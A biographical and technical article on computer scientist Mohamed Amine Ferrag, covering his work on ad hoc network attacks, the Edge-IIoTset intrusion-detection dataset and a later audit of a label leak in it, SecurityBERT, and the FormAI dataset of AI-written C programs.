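# Mohamed Amine Ferrag: career and research, from network security to large language models

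## Education, posts and early research on wireless networks

Mohamed Amine Ferrag is an Algerian computer scientist who works on cybersecurity. He is an associate professor at United Arab Emirates University (UAEU), and since 2023 his research has turned largely to large language models, which are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text and can classify or produce text and code. His best-known contributions are two datasets. Edge-IIoTset holds recorded network traffic for training software to detect attacks, and FormAI is a collection of AI-written C programs labelled for security flaws. He has also written many survey papers, which classify and compare published research.

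Ferrag's early research was on wireless networks in which phones and cars pass on each other's messages, and on how a malicious phone or car can exploit this.

### Degrees and posts

Ferrag earned a bachelor's degree in 2008, a master's in 2010, a PhD in 2014 and a habilitation in 2019, all in computer science at Badji Mokhtar University in Annaba, north-east Algeria. The habilitation, a qualification above the doctorate, allows its holder to direct doctoral research. These dates come from his profile on the website of the software engineering conference FSE 2024, *Mohamed Amine Ferrag*. His Guelma University staff page, *Ferrag Mohamed Amine*, lists the same years for the first three degrees.

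He taught at Guelma University from October 2014 to 2022. He is an assistant professor in the English text of the Guelma page, but an associate professor for the whole period in the FSE profile. Lower on the Guelma page, his grade appears as "MCA" (*maître de conférences* class A), an Algerian university grade that normally requires the habilitation and that its holders usually translate as associate professor. The newest papers on the page date from November 2018, before his habilitation. Most likely he started as an assistant professor and was promoted, somebody at Guelma updated the grade but not the paragraph above it, and the later biography applies his final title to all eight years.

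At Guelma he also supervised students on subjects close to his own. Boughazi and Lakhal's master's thesis, *Attaque de l'homme du milieu dans les réseaux sociaux 4G* (2017), is about man-in-the-middle attacks, in which an attacker sits between two parties and relays what they send. In the same year he edited a book on cryptography for smart electricity grids.

From 2019 to 2022 Ferrag held a second post alongside the first, as a senior researcher at the NAU-Lincoln Joint Research Center of Intelligent Engineering at Nanjing Agricultural University in China. His page in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Mohamed Amine Ferrag*, lists several papers from 2020 to 2022, most of them with Lei Shu, on the security of farms that use the Internet of Things (IoT). The IoT consists of everyday and industrial devices that exchange data over a network, which on a farm might include soil sensors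 and the pumps they control.

In 2022 he moved to the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research institute in Abu Dhabi. His FSE 2024 profile lists him as Lead Researcher at its Artificial Intelligence and Digital Science Research Center. The profile dates from April 2024, so it is better evidence of his position then than of his position when he arrived.

Ferrag joined UAEU in 2025, according to *UAEU Top 1% Journal Honors*, a profile on the recruitment site AcademicJobs, but the month is unknown. The university confirms only that he was there by 19 November of that year, when its announcement *CIT Faculty Member Selected as a Highly Cited Researcher 2025* (2025) described him as an associate professor in the Department of Computer and Network Engineering.

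### The doctoral work: phones that relay for each other

Ferrag's thesis, *La sécurisation des réseaux sociaux mobiles* ("Securing mobile social networks"), belongs to the study of ad hoc networks. An ad hoc network is a wireless network with no central equipment, in which devices relay traffic for one another. Engineers first intended such networks for soldiers and disaster crews. In a mobile social network, the devices are ordinary people's phones, which they use to exchange messages with people nearby who share their interests.

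Such a network is vulnerable to attack in two ways. A phone has to reveal something about its owner, such as an identity, a location or a taste in music, to find other users. It also has to rely on strangers' phones to forward its messages. Ferrag worked on both problems with colleagues at Annaba, Mehdi Nafa and Salim Ghanemi.

In a chapter of *Security and Privacy in Mobile Ad hoc Social Networks*, Ferrag, Nafa and Ghanemi (2014) concentrated on two attacks, the black hole and the wormhole, because they believed earlier work had not completely solved them. They considered both attacks under two standard sets of routing rules, AODV and OLSR. AODV is *reactive*, meaning that a phone looks for a route only when it has something to send. OLSR is *proactive*, meaning that phones constantly announce their links so that each one already has a map of the network.

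Five phones, A, B, C, D and E, are in a row along a street, each within radio range only of the phones next to it. A wants to send a message to E. The real route, A–B–C–D–E, has four hops. Under the AODV routing protocol, A finds it by broadcasting a request for a route to E. Other phones repeat the request until it reaches E or a phone with a recent route to E, and a reply travels back the same way. The reply carries a hop count and a sequence number, and a higher sequence number means newer information.

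**The black hole.** An attacker stands near A with a phone, M.

1. A broadcasts its request, and both B and M receive it.
2. M replies at once that E is one hop away, and attaches a very high sequence number. Both details are false.
3. A compares the replies. The honest one, through B, has more hops and an older number, so A discards it.
4. A sends its messages to M, and M deletes them.

If M drops only some of the messages, researchers call the attack a grey hole. It is harder to notice because radio links lose some traffic anyway. Under OLSR, the attacker gets the same result by having M announce links it does not have, which the other nodes then add to their maps of the network.

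A wormhole attack requires two devices, M near A and N near E, joined by a fast private link such as a cable or a long-range radio.

1. A broadcasts its request. M picks it up and sends it through the private link to N.
2. N broadcasts an exact copy beside E. To E, the request appears to come straight from A.
3. E replies, and the reply returns through N and M to A.
4. A now records E as its direct neighbour, one hop away. The four-hop route loses.

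From then on, traffic between A and E runs through the attacker's link. The attacker can record who talks to whom, drop chosen messages, or cut the link at a damaging moment. The attacker doesn't have to break a code or forge a signature, because M and N only relay genuine messages to a place they should not reach. A defence that checks only authenticity will therefore accept every message that comes through the tunnel.

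Ferrag, Nafa and Ghanemi published three schemes against such attacks. The paper titles in dblp indicate each scheme's purpose, and Ferrag's later survey describes how each works.

ECPDR (2013) offers "conditional" privacy, which in this field means that other users see only a false name but a trusted authority can still identify an offender. It updates each phone's certificate and uses proxy re-signatures, which let an intermediary convert one party's signature into another's but not sign new messages for either.

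SDPP (2014) detects black holes in proactive routing. It combines checks between neighbouring phones with homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it.

EPSA (2016) detects wormholes in reactive routing, again through cooperation between neighbours, and its detection rate rises with the length of the tunnel. In the street example, a tunnel between A and E joins two phones that have no honest neighbour in common, which is odd for phones that are supposedly side by side. A tunnel between A and C would look much more like an ordinary link, because both phones hear B. The short tunnels that EPSA is more likely to miss also do less damage.

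### The 2016 survey and its tables

By October 2016, Ferrag had placed his own schemes in the context of wider research. *Privacy-preserving schemes for Ad Hoc Social Networks* (Ferrag, Maglaras and Ahmim, 2016) compared thirty-three privacy schemes from 2008 to 2016, nineteen of them from 2010 to 2012. The journal version came out in 2017 in *IEEE Communications Surveys & Tutorials*. Leandros Maglaras, then at De Montfort University in Leicester, became Ferrag's most regular co-author. Ahmed Ahmim worked at the University of Larbi Tebessi in Algeria.

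The survey covers networks of phones and of vehicles, which differ in ways that affect how they can be defended. A phone network has perhaps 50 to 100 members and runs on batteries. A vehicle network can be huge and has almost unlimited power, but its members are easier to track because they keep to the roads. Earlier surveys had covered online social networks, or the applications and architecture of mobile social networks, and Ferrag and colleagues saw a need for a survey on privacy.

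They sort the schemes by what each protects, such as location, identity, anonymity or shared interests. Schemes that protect location usually rely on pseudonyms, temporary names that a car changes from time to time. If one car changes its name on an empty road, an observer can connect the old name to the new one. Several schemes therefore have cars change names together at a "social spot", such as a busy junction or a free car park, where the observer cannot tell which new name belongs to which car. They also criticise some of the schemes. For example, one proposal divides the road network into cells, each with its own server handing out pseudonyms, and they judge that so many servers would make it too costly to be feasible.

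Attacks fall into five groups, according to whether they exploit identity, location, eavesdropping, the manipulation of users or the disruption of a service. Some of the defences are simple enough to write down. In a replay attack, an attacker records the signed message with which A proves its identity to B, and sends it to B again later. One defence is to put the sending time *T* in the message and have the receiver, whose clock shows *T′* on arrival, accept it only if

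|*T′* − *T*| ≤ Δ*T*,

where Δ*T* is the longest believable delay. This stops a message from yesterday. It does not stop a wormhole, which relays messages as they are sent, unless Δ*T* is extremely small.

A scheme called SPRING looks for black and grey holes among vehicles by statistics. It takes a value *X<sub>i</sub>* for each vehicle *i* in the set *V*, computes the average *X̄* over all of them, and measures how far each vehicle lies from it:

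*d*(*X<sub>i</sub>*) = |*X<sub>i</sub>* − *X̄*|, with *X̄* = (1/|*V*|) Σ *X<sub>i</sub>*.

A vehicle whose distance exceeds one threshold counts as a grey hole, and one whose distance exceeds another counts as a black hole.

The core of the survey is two large tables, one for phones and one for vehicles. Each row is an attack and each column is a scheme. Each cell holds a tick for full protection, a zero for partial protection or a cross for none. The first table covers fourteen schemes and the second covers eighteen, thirty-two in all. A 2015 scheme by Rabieh and colleagues is in neither. Ferrag used this format repeatedly in later work.

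Ferrag and colleagues justify a tick by pointing to a feature of the scheme's design or to a proof in the original paper, and they list no experiments among the survey's contributions. The attacks in the tables also come largely from the same papers as the schemes. In the table for vehicles, sixteen of the twenty-one attacks have exactly one scheme with full marks, and it is often the scheme whose designers had raised that attack. For the phone schemes, Ferrag and colleagues found only one paper that discussed spam. That paper's scheme has the only tick for spam, and the other thirteen have crosses. A cross can therefore mean either that a scheme fails against an attack or only that nobody had checked.

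Three of the columns are Ferrag's own schemes.

| Scheme | Attack it resists, according to the text | Grade on black holes | Grade on wormholes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECPDR (2013) | Wormhole | Full | Partial |
| SDPP (2014) | Black hole | Full | Partial |
| EPSA (2016) | Wormhole | Partial | Full |

Among the fourteen phone schemes, no others have full marks on either attack. Given how the rows came about, this is less suspicious than it looks, because Ferrag had worked on these two attacks for years and most of the other designers had worked on other problems. His schemes also have crosses, for instance on forgery, collusion and Sybil attacks, in which one attacker poses as many users. Still, Ferrag graded his own work without an outside check.

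The survey is more clearly inconsistent about ECPDR. Its grading table lists ECPDR as fully resistant to black holes and partially resistant to wormholes, but the text and a separate table on hole attacks present it as a defence against wormholes. The partial grade is easier to believe, since ECPDR relies on signatures and a wormhole delivers messages with valid signatures. The survey also defines all "hole attacks" by the tunnel the attacker builds, which fits wormholes but not black holes, where the attacker works alone. The survey is still useful as a guide to who proposed what, but a reader choosing a defence from the ticks in its tables would need to check the original papers.

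### Later surveys, publication totals and honours

Soon after the survey with Maglaras and Ahmim, Helge Janicke became a regular co-author with Ferrag and Maglaras, and the three wrote surveys of neighbouring fields with various others. dblp lists *Authentication Protocols for Internet of Things* (2017), on how devices prove their identity to each other; *Security for 4G and 5G cellular networks* (2018); and *Blockchain Technologies for the Internet of Things* (2019), on ledgers that many computers share so that no single one can alter the record unnoticed. Maglaras was still writing with Ferrag in 2025.

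Ferrag's output grew quickly, from three journal articles in dblp by the end of 2016 to seventeen by the end of 2019 and eighty by 12 May 2025. By then the bibliography held 142 entries under his name: the eighty journal articles, 23 conference papers, 33 preprints, three datasets, two edited volumes of proceedings and one book chapter. There are fewer separate works, because many of the preprints, including that of the 2016 survey, are early versions of articles also counted in the journal total. But dblp also omits some of his work, such as the 2014 chapter on wormholes and black holes. According to his FSE 2024 biography, he had more than 140 journal and conference papers a year earlier, compared with the 103 in dblp in May 2025. Gaps in the bibliography may explain part of the difference.

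According to the same biography, Ferrag won a 2021 best paper award from *IEEE Transactions on Engineering Management*. The biography does not name the paper, but dblp lists only one of his papers in that journal, *DeepCoin* (2020), written with Maglaras, on trading energy over a smart grid. He also received a Scopus Algeria Award in 2022 and was on Stanford University's list of the most-cited 2% of scientists every year from 2020 to 2023.

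In November 2025, UAEU announced that Ferrag had been named to the annual list of Highly Cited Researchers from Clarivate, the company that runs the Web of Science citation database. The university wrote that this put him among the top 1% of researchers worldwide, but Clarivate's *Highly Cited Researchers 2025* (2025) explains that the 1% refers to papers. A candidate must have written several papers over the past eleven years that rank in the top 1% by citations for their field and year. About one in a thousand researchers makes the list, and UAEU's own figures, 6,868 names out of nearly nine million scientists, give an even smaller share.

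Ferrag is listed in the Cross-Field category, which Clarivate's *Highly Cited Researchers* (2026) reserves for people whose highly cited papers are spread over several fields, with too few in any one field to qualify there. This fits Ferrag, who has published on farms, power grids, cars and phones. Clarivate also reviews the list and removes some names. Times Higher Education's *'Hyperprolific authors' omitted from highly cited researcher list* (2025) reported that hundreds of academics lost a place that year for publishing at an extreme rate. The listing therefore shows that other researchers cite Ferrag's papers very often and that he passed Clarivate's review, but not that his results are correct. Surveys, which make up much of his work, also tend to collect more citations than experiments.

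Clarivate published its 2026 list of 6,802 names on 18 November 2026. It compiles a new list each year, so Ferrag's place on the 2025 list does not establish that he is on the 2026 one.

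## Intrusion detection and the Edge-IIoTset dataset

Each scheme from Ferrag's doctoral years counters one or two attacks that he had studied beforehand. By 2020 he was also working on intrusion detection systems, which examine network traffic or logs and flag likely attacks. Many of these systems use machine learning to recognise attacks from examples rather than from written descriptions. In 2022 he and four colleagues published a large collection of examples, Edge-IIoTset, which became a standard test for detectors on the industrial Internet of Things (IIoT). However, Mostafa Galal showed in *Provenance, Not Behaviour* (August 2026) that the preparation steps that come with the dataset reveal the answers that detectors are supposed to work out.

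### How a detector learns, and how researchers score it

To get examples, researchers record a network's traffic, first while it runs normally and then while they attack it. They turn each packet into one row of a table. The columns, called features, hold properties such as the packet's length or protocol, and a further column holds the label, "normal" or "attack". The researchers know the labels because they launched the attacks. On a live network hardly anyone knows which packets are malicious, so the field depends on a few public datasets.

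Researchers commonly train the detector on 80% of the rows and test it on the other 20%, with the labels hidden. During training, the detector predicts each row's label and adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside the model, until its predictions fit the labels. The test can expose a model that has only memorised its training rows, but not a column that accidentally reveals the label, because the column reveals it in the test rows too.

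The simplest score is accuracy, the share of rows the detector labels correctly, but a useless detector can still score high. The smaller of the two prepared files in Edge-IIoTset has 157,800 rows, of which 133,499 are attacks, so a program that labels every row an attack has an accuracy of 0.846.

Macro-F1 is harder to fool. For each class, precision *P* is the share of the detector's answers for that class that are right, and recall *R* is the share of the class that it finds. The two combine into

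*F*1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

and macro-F1 is the plain average of *F*1 over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The program that always answers "attack" has *P* = 0.846 and *R* = 1 on attacks, so its *F*1 there is 0.917. It finds no normal traffic at all, which gives it an *F*1 of 0 on that class and a macro-F1 of only 0.458.

### Training across farms that keep their data

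Ferrag's comparative study of deep learning for intrusion detection, which dblp lists under 2020, describes 35 datasets and analyses seven kinds of neural network. In a related paper, *Deep Learning Techniques for Cyber Security Intrusion Detection*, Ferrag, Maglaras and Janicke ran seven techniques on the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset. They tested whether each model could distinguish attacks from normal traffic and identify the type of attack.

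Training of this sort usually needs all the records in one place. The owner of a farm or factory may not want to hand them over, and the connection may be too slow to carry them. Ferrag, Friha and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Deep Learning for Cyber Security in the Internet of Things*, examined an alternative that Google had proposed, federated learning. With three farms it would go like this:

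1. A server sends all three the same model.
2. Each farm trains the model on its own traffic.
3. Each farm sends back the model's new parameters, but no traffic.
4. The server averages the parameters and sends out the result, and the cycle repeats.

The usual averaging rule, FedAvg, gives more weight to sites with more data. If farm *k* has *n<sub>k</sub>* of the *n* rows and returns parameters *w<sub>k</sub>*, the new model is

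*w* = Σ (*n<sub>k</sub>*/*n*) *w<sub>k</sub>*.

Ferrag and colleagues compared centralised and federated training with three kinds of neural network on three IoT datasets. They concluded that federated training protects privacy better and detects attacks more accurately. The accuracy claim is surprising, since a central server would have all the sites' records. Federated training improves privacy by design, but the protection is incomplete. The paper also discusses inference attacks, which extract information about private data from what the participants share, and poisoning attacks, in which a participant sends parameters that make the joint model misjudge certain traffic.

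Ferrag applied these ideas to farms mainly with Lei Shu, whom he worked with in Nanjing, and Othmane Friha of Badji Mokhtar University in Annaba. The three wrote surveys of smart agriculture and of intrusion detection for it, then built a detector. In *FELIDS* (2022), devices on a farm network train three types of neural network locally and share only their model updates. Friha, Ferrag and colleagues again reported better privacy and the highest accuracy.

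They tested FELIDS on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, MQTTset and InSDN. The first imitates a company's network, the second a set of household and building sensors, and the third a network under central software control. None of them comes from a farm, so the results are weak evidence of how well FELIDS would work on one.

### Building Edge-IIoTset

*Edge-IIoTset* (2022) used devices much closer to farm equipment. Ferrag, Friha, Djallel Hamouda of Guelma University, Maglaras and Janicke built a testbed for it with more than ten types of device, including sensors for soil moisture, water level, acidity, temperature and heart rate.

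The testbed has seven layers, with the sensors at the bottom. Above them are edge computers close to the devices, a network that software controls centrally, a "fog" layer of computing between the edge and the cloud, a blockchain, a layer that runs network equipment as software, and the cloud. The team recorded normal traffic from each kind of sensor separately, then launched fourteen attacks and recorded each one separately.

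| Threat | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Denial of service | Floods of TCP SYN, UDP, ICMP or HTTP traffic |
| Information gathering | Port scanning, operating-system fingerprinting, vulnerability scanning |
| Man in the middle | Interception by forged ARP and DNS messages |
| Injection | SQL injection, cross-site scripting, malicious uploads |
| Malware | Backdoor, password cracking, ransomware |

Ferrag and colleagues kept 61 of 1,176 candidate features. They prepared two ready-to-use files, one of 157,800 rows for traditional machine learning and one of 2,219,201 rows for deep learning. Each file has the 61 features, a column marking each row as normal or attack, and a column naming the attack. They evaluated traditional and deep models on the data in both centralised and federated training, which gave later researchers a baseline for each.

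The dataset spread quickly. On its download page, last updated in April 2023, Ferrag, Friha and colleagues reported that it ranked in the top 1% of publications in the Web of Science by citations. Hamouda and Friha later wrote separate papers with Ferrag on federated detection for industrial networks, and Ferrag later tested SecurityBERT, a language model for detecting attacks, on Edge-IIoTset. Scores on the dataset are typically very high. Galal cites accuracies of 99.27%, from Fraihat and colleagues (2026), and 99.94%, from Hasan and colleagues (2025).

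### Two spellings of zero

Galal, a computer engineer at Alexandria University in Egypt, had planned to build a detector for farms using Edge-IIoTset, and checked the dataset's features before training anything.

Many of the sensors publish their readings through MQTT, a lightweight messaging protocol in which each message has a topic. A packet that carries no MQTT message has no topic, so the dataset has a zero in its place. But the team converted the normal and attack recordings into tables separately, and the zero in the MQTT columns came out as `0` for normal traffic and `0.0` for attack traffic.

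This matters if a user's code treats `0` and `0.0` as different values, which can happen with the data preparation code on the download page. That code deletes fifteen columns, such as addresses and message contents, then replaces each of seven others with a set of yes/no columns, one for every distinct value. The replacement step uses pandas, a Python library. Pandas reads a purely numerical column as numbers, so `0` and `0.0` become identical. If a column also contains words, pandas can keep the whole column as text, and the two spellings remain different values. The `mqtt.topic` column contains words because one sensor's topic is "Temperature_and_Humidity".

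Here are two made-up rows, one for an ordinary packet from a soil sensor and one for a packet from a port scan. Neither packet carries an MQTT message.

| | Soil sensor | Port scan |
|---|---|---|
| `mqtt.topic` before the recipe | `0` | `0.0` |
| New column `mqtt.topic-0` | 1 | 0 |
| New column `mqtt.topic-0.0` | 0 | 1 |
| New column `mqtt.topic-Temperature_and_Humidity` | 0 | 0 |
| Label (1 = attack) | 0 | 1 |

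The column `mqtt.topic-0.0` now matches the label, in every row of the smaller file by Galal's counts. The value `0.0` occurs in all 133,499 attack rows and nowhere else. Normal rows contain either `0` (23,055 rows) or the sensor's name (1,246 rows). A detector can therefore get a perfect score using only this column, which records only which batch of files a row came from.

Three more of the seven columns, two for MQTT and one for the length of a domain-name query, also separate the classes perfectly. Galal trained a simple decision tree on each of the four alone, and each tree had an accuracy of 1.0000 on unseen rows. In the other three columns, which concern web traffic, the spellings are reversed. `0` appears only in attacks, but `0.0` appears in both classes, so these columns reveal the label for only 19% to 40% of rows. A tree trained on one of them has an accuracy of 0.8460, no better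 than always predicting "attack".

Galal then trained six standard classifiers on data prepared by the recipe and again on corrected data. Galal divided the rows into five parts, held out each part in turn for testing, and repeated the procedure three times, so each score is an average over fifteen tests.

| Classifier | Accuracy, recipe | Accuracy, corrected | Macro-F1, corrected | Loss of macro-F1 |
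|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 1.0000 | 0.9752 | 0.9503 | 0.0497 |
| Random forest | 1.0000 | 0.9658 | 0.9343 | 0.0657 |
| Decision tree | 1.0000 | 0.9610 | 0.9271 | 0.0729 |
| Small neural network | 0.99998 | 0.9095 | 0.7858 | 0.2142 |
| Logistic regression | 1.0000 | 0.8993 | 0.7567 | 0.2433 |
| Naive Bayes | 1.0000 | 0.8742 | 0.6995 | 0.3005 |

The clearest example is naive Bayes, which Galal included as a warning signal. It assumes that features vary independently within each class, which is far too crude for real traffic. With the recipe it made no mistakes, but with corrected data its accuracy is barely above the 0.846 that a program would get by labeling everything an attack.

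Two larger neural networks were no more resistant to the flaw. Both had an accuracy of 1.0000 with the recipe, and their macro-F1 fell by more than 0.21 after correction. On the file for deep learning, all six standard classifiers again scored 1.0000 with the recipe, and naive Bayes fell to a macro-F1 of 0.5190 after correction.

Galal's correction has four parts. The first gives all the zeros a single spelling. The others remove duplicate rows, replace long pieces of text with properties such as their length, and delete any column that still separates the classes almost perfectly. Galal did not test every combination of the four, so the losses in the table do not measure the effect of the spelling alone. The spelling very probably accounts for most of the drop, however, because duplicates make up only 0.52% of the smaller file and a separate check showed that the treatment of text had little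 effect.

### How much of the published work it affects

The audit has a single author, but anyone can easily check its central claim by opening the files as text and counting the two spellings. Galal published a script that does this. Galal used the free copy on Kaggle, a site for sharing datasets, and Ferrag's own download page directs readers to that copy, so an altered third-party version is unlikely to explain the finding.

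Galal considers the recordings sound and the labels correct, and does not call any particular published result wrong, because papers seldom describe their data preparation in enough detail to tell. Researchers who left out the four columns, or who used only numerical features, avoided the problem. Galal also exempts those who worked from the raw recordings, but this is true only of the original packet recordings, because the separate tables for each sensor and attack already contain the two spellings.

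A different encoding does not remove the flaw. A common alternative to the recipe gives each distinct value its own number, so `0` and `0.0` still get different numbers. Hasan and colleagues used an encoding of this kind, and their best model classified all 30,440 test rows correctly. Galal considers this exactly what the flaw would produce, but does not attribute their result to it without a list of the columns they used.

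The flaw went unreported for four years. Galal suggests three reasons: pandas often hides the difference between the spellings, a near-perfect score does not prompt anyone to look for errors, and the recipe came from the dataset's creators. The first can only be part of the explanation, because there is no leak when pandas merges the two spellings. Testing habits may also have contributed. Galal cites a review by Reddy and Kumar (2026), who found no study of Edge-IIoTset that had rotated the test rows as Galal did. But rotation alone would not have exposed the flaw, because the scores stay perfect after it.

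### The dataset rebuilt for farms

The ready-made files are also less useful for studying farms, because they contain almost no traffic in Modbus, the protocol that controllers use to operate pumps and valves, and don't identify which sensor most rows came from. The separate recordings include Modbus traffic and identify the sensors, so Galal used them to build a new dataset, AgriEdge, with 1,276,122 rows and zero written the same way throughout. None of the columns Galal checked in AgriEdge reveals the label for more than 3% of rows.

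AgriEdge allows a test closer to what happens when a farmer installs new equipment. Galal left one device's normal traffic out of training, then tested the detectors on that traffic. They were scored by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of normal traffic and the share of attack traffic classified correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. When the missing device measured soil moisture, water level or acidity, every detector except naive Bayes scored at least 0.988. When it was the Modbus device, random forest scored 0.5083, down from 0.9988 in an ordinary test. Modbus is the only control protocol in the data, so the low score may be due to that one recording rather than to control equipment in general.

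Galal also tried federated training, the method behind FELIDS. Giving each participant only one type of device lowered macro-F1 by just 0.0037 compared with dividing the rows at random, even though differences in equipment could make the participants' models harder to average.

Sending the parameters was the bigger obstacle. Galal's model has 28,450 parameters, or about 910,000 bits at the usual 32 bits each. LoRaWAN, a low-power radio link common in remote areas, carries 5,470 bits a second in Galal's calculation, so one participant takes nearly three minutes to send its update. A round with five participants taking turns takes almost fourteen minutes, and twenty rounds take 4.6 hours, not counting legal limits on how long such radios may transmit. Over rural 4G, twenty rounds take about 18 seconds.

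## The turn to language models in Abu Dhabi

Ferrag moved to TII in 2022, and his publications began to change subject the next year. None of his titles in dblp from before 2023 mentions language models or generative AI, which produces new text, code, images or data. The first to mention generative AI is a March 2023 preprint with Mérouane Debbah and Muna Al-Hawawreh on hunting for threats in 6G networks, the planned successors to 5G. The first to mention large language models (LLMs) is a paper on repairing software from that May. The change reached journals later, and none of his nineteen journal articles from 2023 has either term in its title.

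Three co-authors supplied much of the expertise. Debbah, a specialist in telecommunications and AI, was at TII in 2023 and later at Khalifa University, also in Abu Dhabi. Norbert Tihanyi, of TII and later also Eötvös Loránd University in Budapest, had experience in security and led the work on several datasets. Lucas Cordeiro, of the University of Manchester, works on program verification, which uses mathematics to establish what a program can and cannot do. He is one of the developers of ESBMC, the verification tool used in several of the joint papers.

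By 12 May 2025, dblp listed fifteen works by Ferrag with Tihanyi, eleven with Debbah and eleven with Cordeiro, counting a preprint and its published version as one. All four researchers wrote four of these works together. Ferrag is first author of the papers on the two detection models, SecurityBERT and SecureFalcon, and Tihanyi is first author of those on the FormAI datasets and the CyberMetric benchmark. Later versions of the SecureFalcon and FormAI papers list Ferrag at Guelma University again, so he may have left TII some time before he joined UAEU.

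### SecurityBERT: network traffic as text

Network traffic is mostly numbers, and language models learn from text. Ferrag, Ndhlovu and colleagues (2023), in *Revolutionizing Cyber Threat Detection with Large Language Models*, dealt with this by turning the numbers into a kind of text. Their detector, SecurityBERT, is a small version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They trained and tested it on Edge-IIoTset, as follows:

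1. They removed fields that were specific to one network or hard to encode, such as IP addresses, timestamps and message contents.
2. They joined the name of each remaining field to its value. A web request might contain `http.method$GET` and `tcp.dstport$80`.
3. They replaced each of these strings with its hash, a fixed-length code computed from the text. The same string always gives the same code, and a tiny change gives a completely different one.
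4. They put the codes for one row of data in a sequence, like words in a sentence, and split them into tokens from a vocabulary of 5,000 short pieces.
5. They trained the model on these sequences, so that it learned which pieces tend to occur together.
6. They added a final layer that gives a probability for normal traffic and for each of fourteen attacks, and trained the whole model on labelled rows.

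The hashes are also meant to keep the traffic private, so that an untrusted server could classify it. That protection is weak for fields with few possible values. The encoding has no secret key, so anyone who knows the method can hash all 65,536 port numbers and see which one matches. Hashing also destroys the order of numbers. The hash of a 100-byte packet length is no more similar to the hash for 101 bytes than to the hash for 1,000, so the model has little information about values that did not occur in training.

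SecurityBERT classified 98.2% of the test rows correctly, which Ferrag and colleagues believed was the highest accuracy yet achieved on the task. However, about 73% of the 441,371 rows were normal traffic, and some attacks were very rare, with only 80 man-in-the-middle rows. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), a survey, lists an F1 of 0.840 for the model. If this is the macro average, as the gap from 98.2% suggests, SecurityBERT did much worse on some attacks than its accuracy implies. The survey also notes that SecurityBERT's ability to generalise to other data was not verified.

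Ferrag and colleagues give the model's size as 11 million parameters and 16.7 MB, but these figures belong to two different versions they describe. The version with four layers of width 256 has exactly the 11,174,415 parameters they report, which would take up about 45 MB at the usual 32 bits each. The version with two layers of width 128 has about 4.4 million, which fits the 16.7 MB. Both are small for a language model. The reported time for a classification on an ordinary processor is under 0.15 seconds in one place and under 0.3 seconds in another. If the faster figure is for a single packet, a device checking packets one by one could handle about seven a second, far too few during a flood attack.

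SecurityBERT may also have benefited from the flaw that Galal found in Edge-IIoTset, where an empty field is often `0` in normal traffic and `0.0` in attacks. Ferrag and colleagues encode a missing web method as `http.method$0`. If their code read the columns as text, the two spellings would have produced unrelated hashes, and the model could easily have learned to tell them apart. If it read them as numbers, the difference would have disappeared.

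It is unknown whether the flaw affected SecurityBERT. Every encoded row had at least 619 tokens, but the model accepted only 512. The lost tokens probably came from the end of the row, where the dataset has its MQTT columns, including some of those that reveal the label. The model's accuracy doesn't settle the question either, because the flaw separates attacks from normal traffic without identifying the attack. Retraining the model with zero written the same way throughout the data would show whether the flaw had an effect.

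The paper has nonetheless been influential. Khalifa University's page for it lists 244 citations in Scopus. In *Anomaly Based Intrusion Detection using Large Language Models* (2024), Maasaoui, Battou and colleagues also used BERT and reported near-perfect accuracy on the same data. The same question about the zeros applies to their result.

### FormAI and what a program checker can prove

In *The FormAI Dataset* (2023), Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues studied how often an LLM writes insecure code when nobody corrects it. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo write 112,000 small programs in C, a language common in IoT devices. To keep the programs varied, each prompt combined one of 200 tasks, such as a QR code reader, with one of 100 styles, such as "excited" or "mathematical". Generating the programs took less than a day and cost about $200.

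ESBMC then labelled the programs by bounded model checking, which searches all runs of a program up to a fixed length for one that breaks a stated rule. This short piece of C, written here as an illustration, breaks one:

```c
int a[4];
for (int n = 0; n <= 4; n++)
    a[n] = 0;
```

The array `a` has four places, numbered 0 to 3. The loop should stop at 3, but the programmer typed `<=` instead of `<`. On its fifth pass it writes to `a[4]`, which is outside the array and may hold other data. Attackers can sometimes use such an overrun to take control of a program.

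The checker turns the search into a logical formula. For runs of up to *k* steps it is

BMC(*k*) = *I*(*s*<sub>1</sub>) ∧ ⋀<sub>*i*=1…*k*−1</sub> *T*(*s<sub>i</sub>*, *s*<sub>*i*+1</sub>) ∧ ⋁<sub>*i*=1…*k*</sub> ¬*φ*(*s<sub>i</sub>*).

*s<sub>i</sub>* is the state of the program at step *i*. *I* requires the first state to be a valid start, *T* requires each state to follow from the one before, and *φ* is the safety rule. The last part of the formula requires at least one state to break that rule. A program called a solver looks for values that make the whole formula true. If it finds them, they describe a run that breaks the rule, called a counterexample.

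If each pass through the loop counts as one step, *I* is *n* = 0, *T* adds 1 to *n* as long as the result is at most 4, and *φ* is 0 ≤ *n* ≤ 3.

| Bound *k* | Values of *n* the checker examines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | No flaw found |
| 4 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | No flaw found |
| 5 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Flaw found at *n* = 4 |

The program passes the check with a bound of 4, even though its flaw occurs on every run. A clean result proves safety only if the checker has shown that no run continues past the bound. With `<` in place of `<=`, the loop would end after four iterations, so a bound of 4 would be enough.

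For the first FormAI dataset, the team limited ESBMC to one pass through each loop and 30 seconds per program. ESBMC found flaws in 57,389 of the 106,139 programs it processed, or 54%. The 51.24% that the team usually cites is the share of all 112,000 programs in the dataset. The team labelled the others "NOT VULNERABLE up to bound k". The wording was careful, but the label also covered programs on which ESBMC had run out of time.

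In *How secure is AI-generated Code*, Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues (2024) conceded that checking only one pass through each loop had given a "false impression" of success. For a larger dataset, FormAI-v2, they removed this bound and gave ESBMC up to 500 seconds per program. In a trial on 1,000 programs, the new settings exposed flaws in 519, compared with 421 when ESBMC checked one pass through each loop with a 100-second limit.

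FormAI-v2 has 331,000 programs written by nine LLMs, or 310,531 after near-duplicates are removed. ESBMC found flaws in 192,757 of the remaining programs (62.07%), with an average of about four per flawed program. The share was 51% in the original FormAI dataset. Most of the rise probably comes from a more thorough search rather than from newer models writing worse code, since GPT-3.5-turbo's own share rose to 65%.

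| Model | Flaw found | No flaw in a complete search | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 67.01% | 11.62% | 16.30% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 65.07% | 7.29% | 26.09% |
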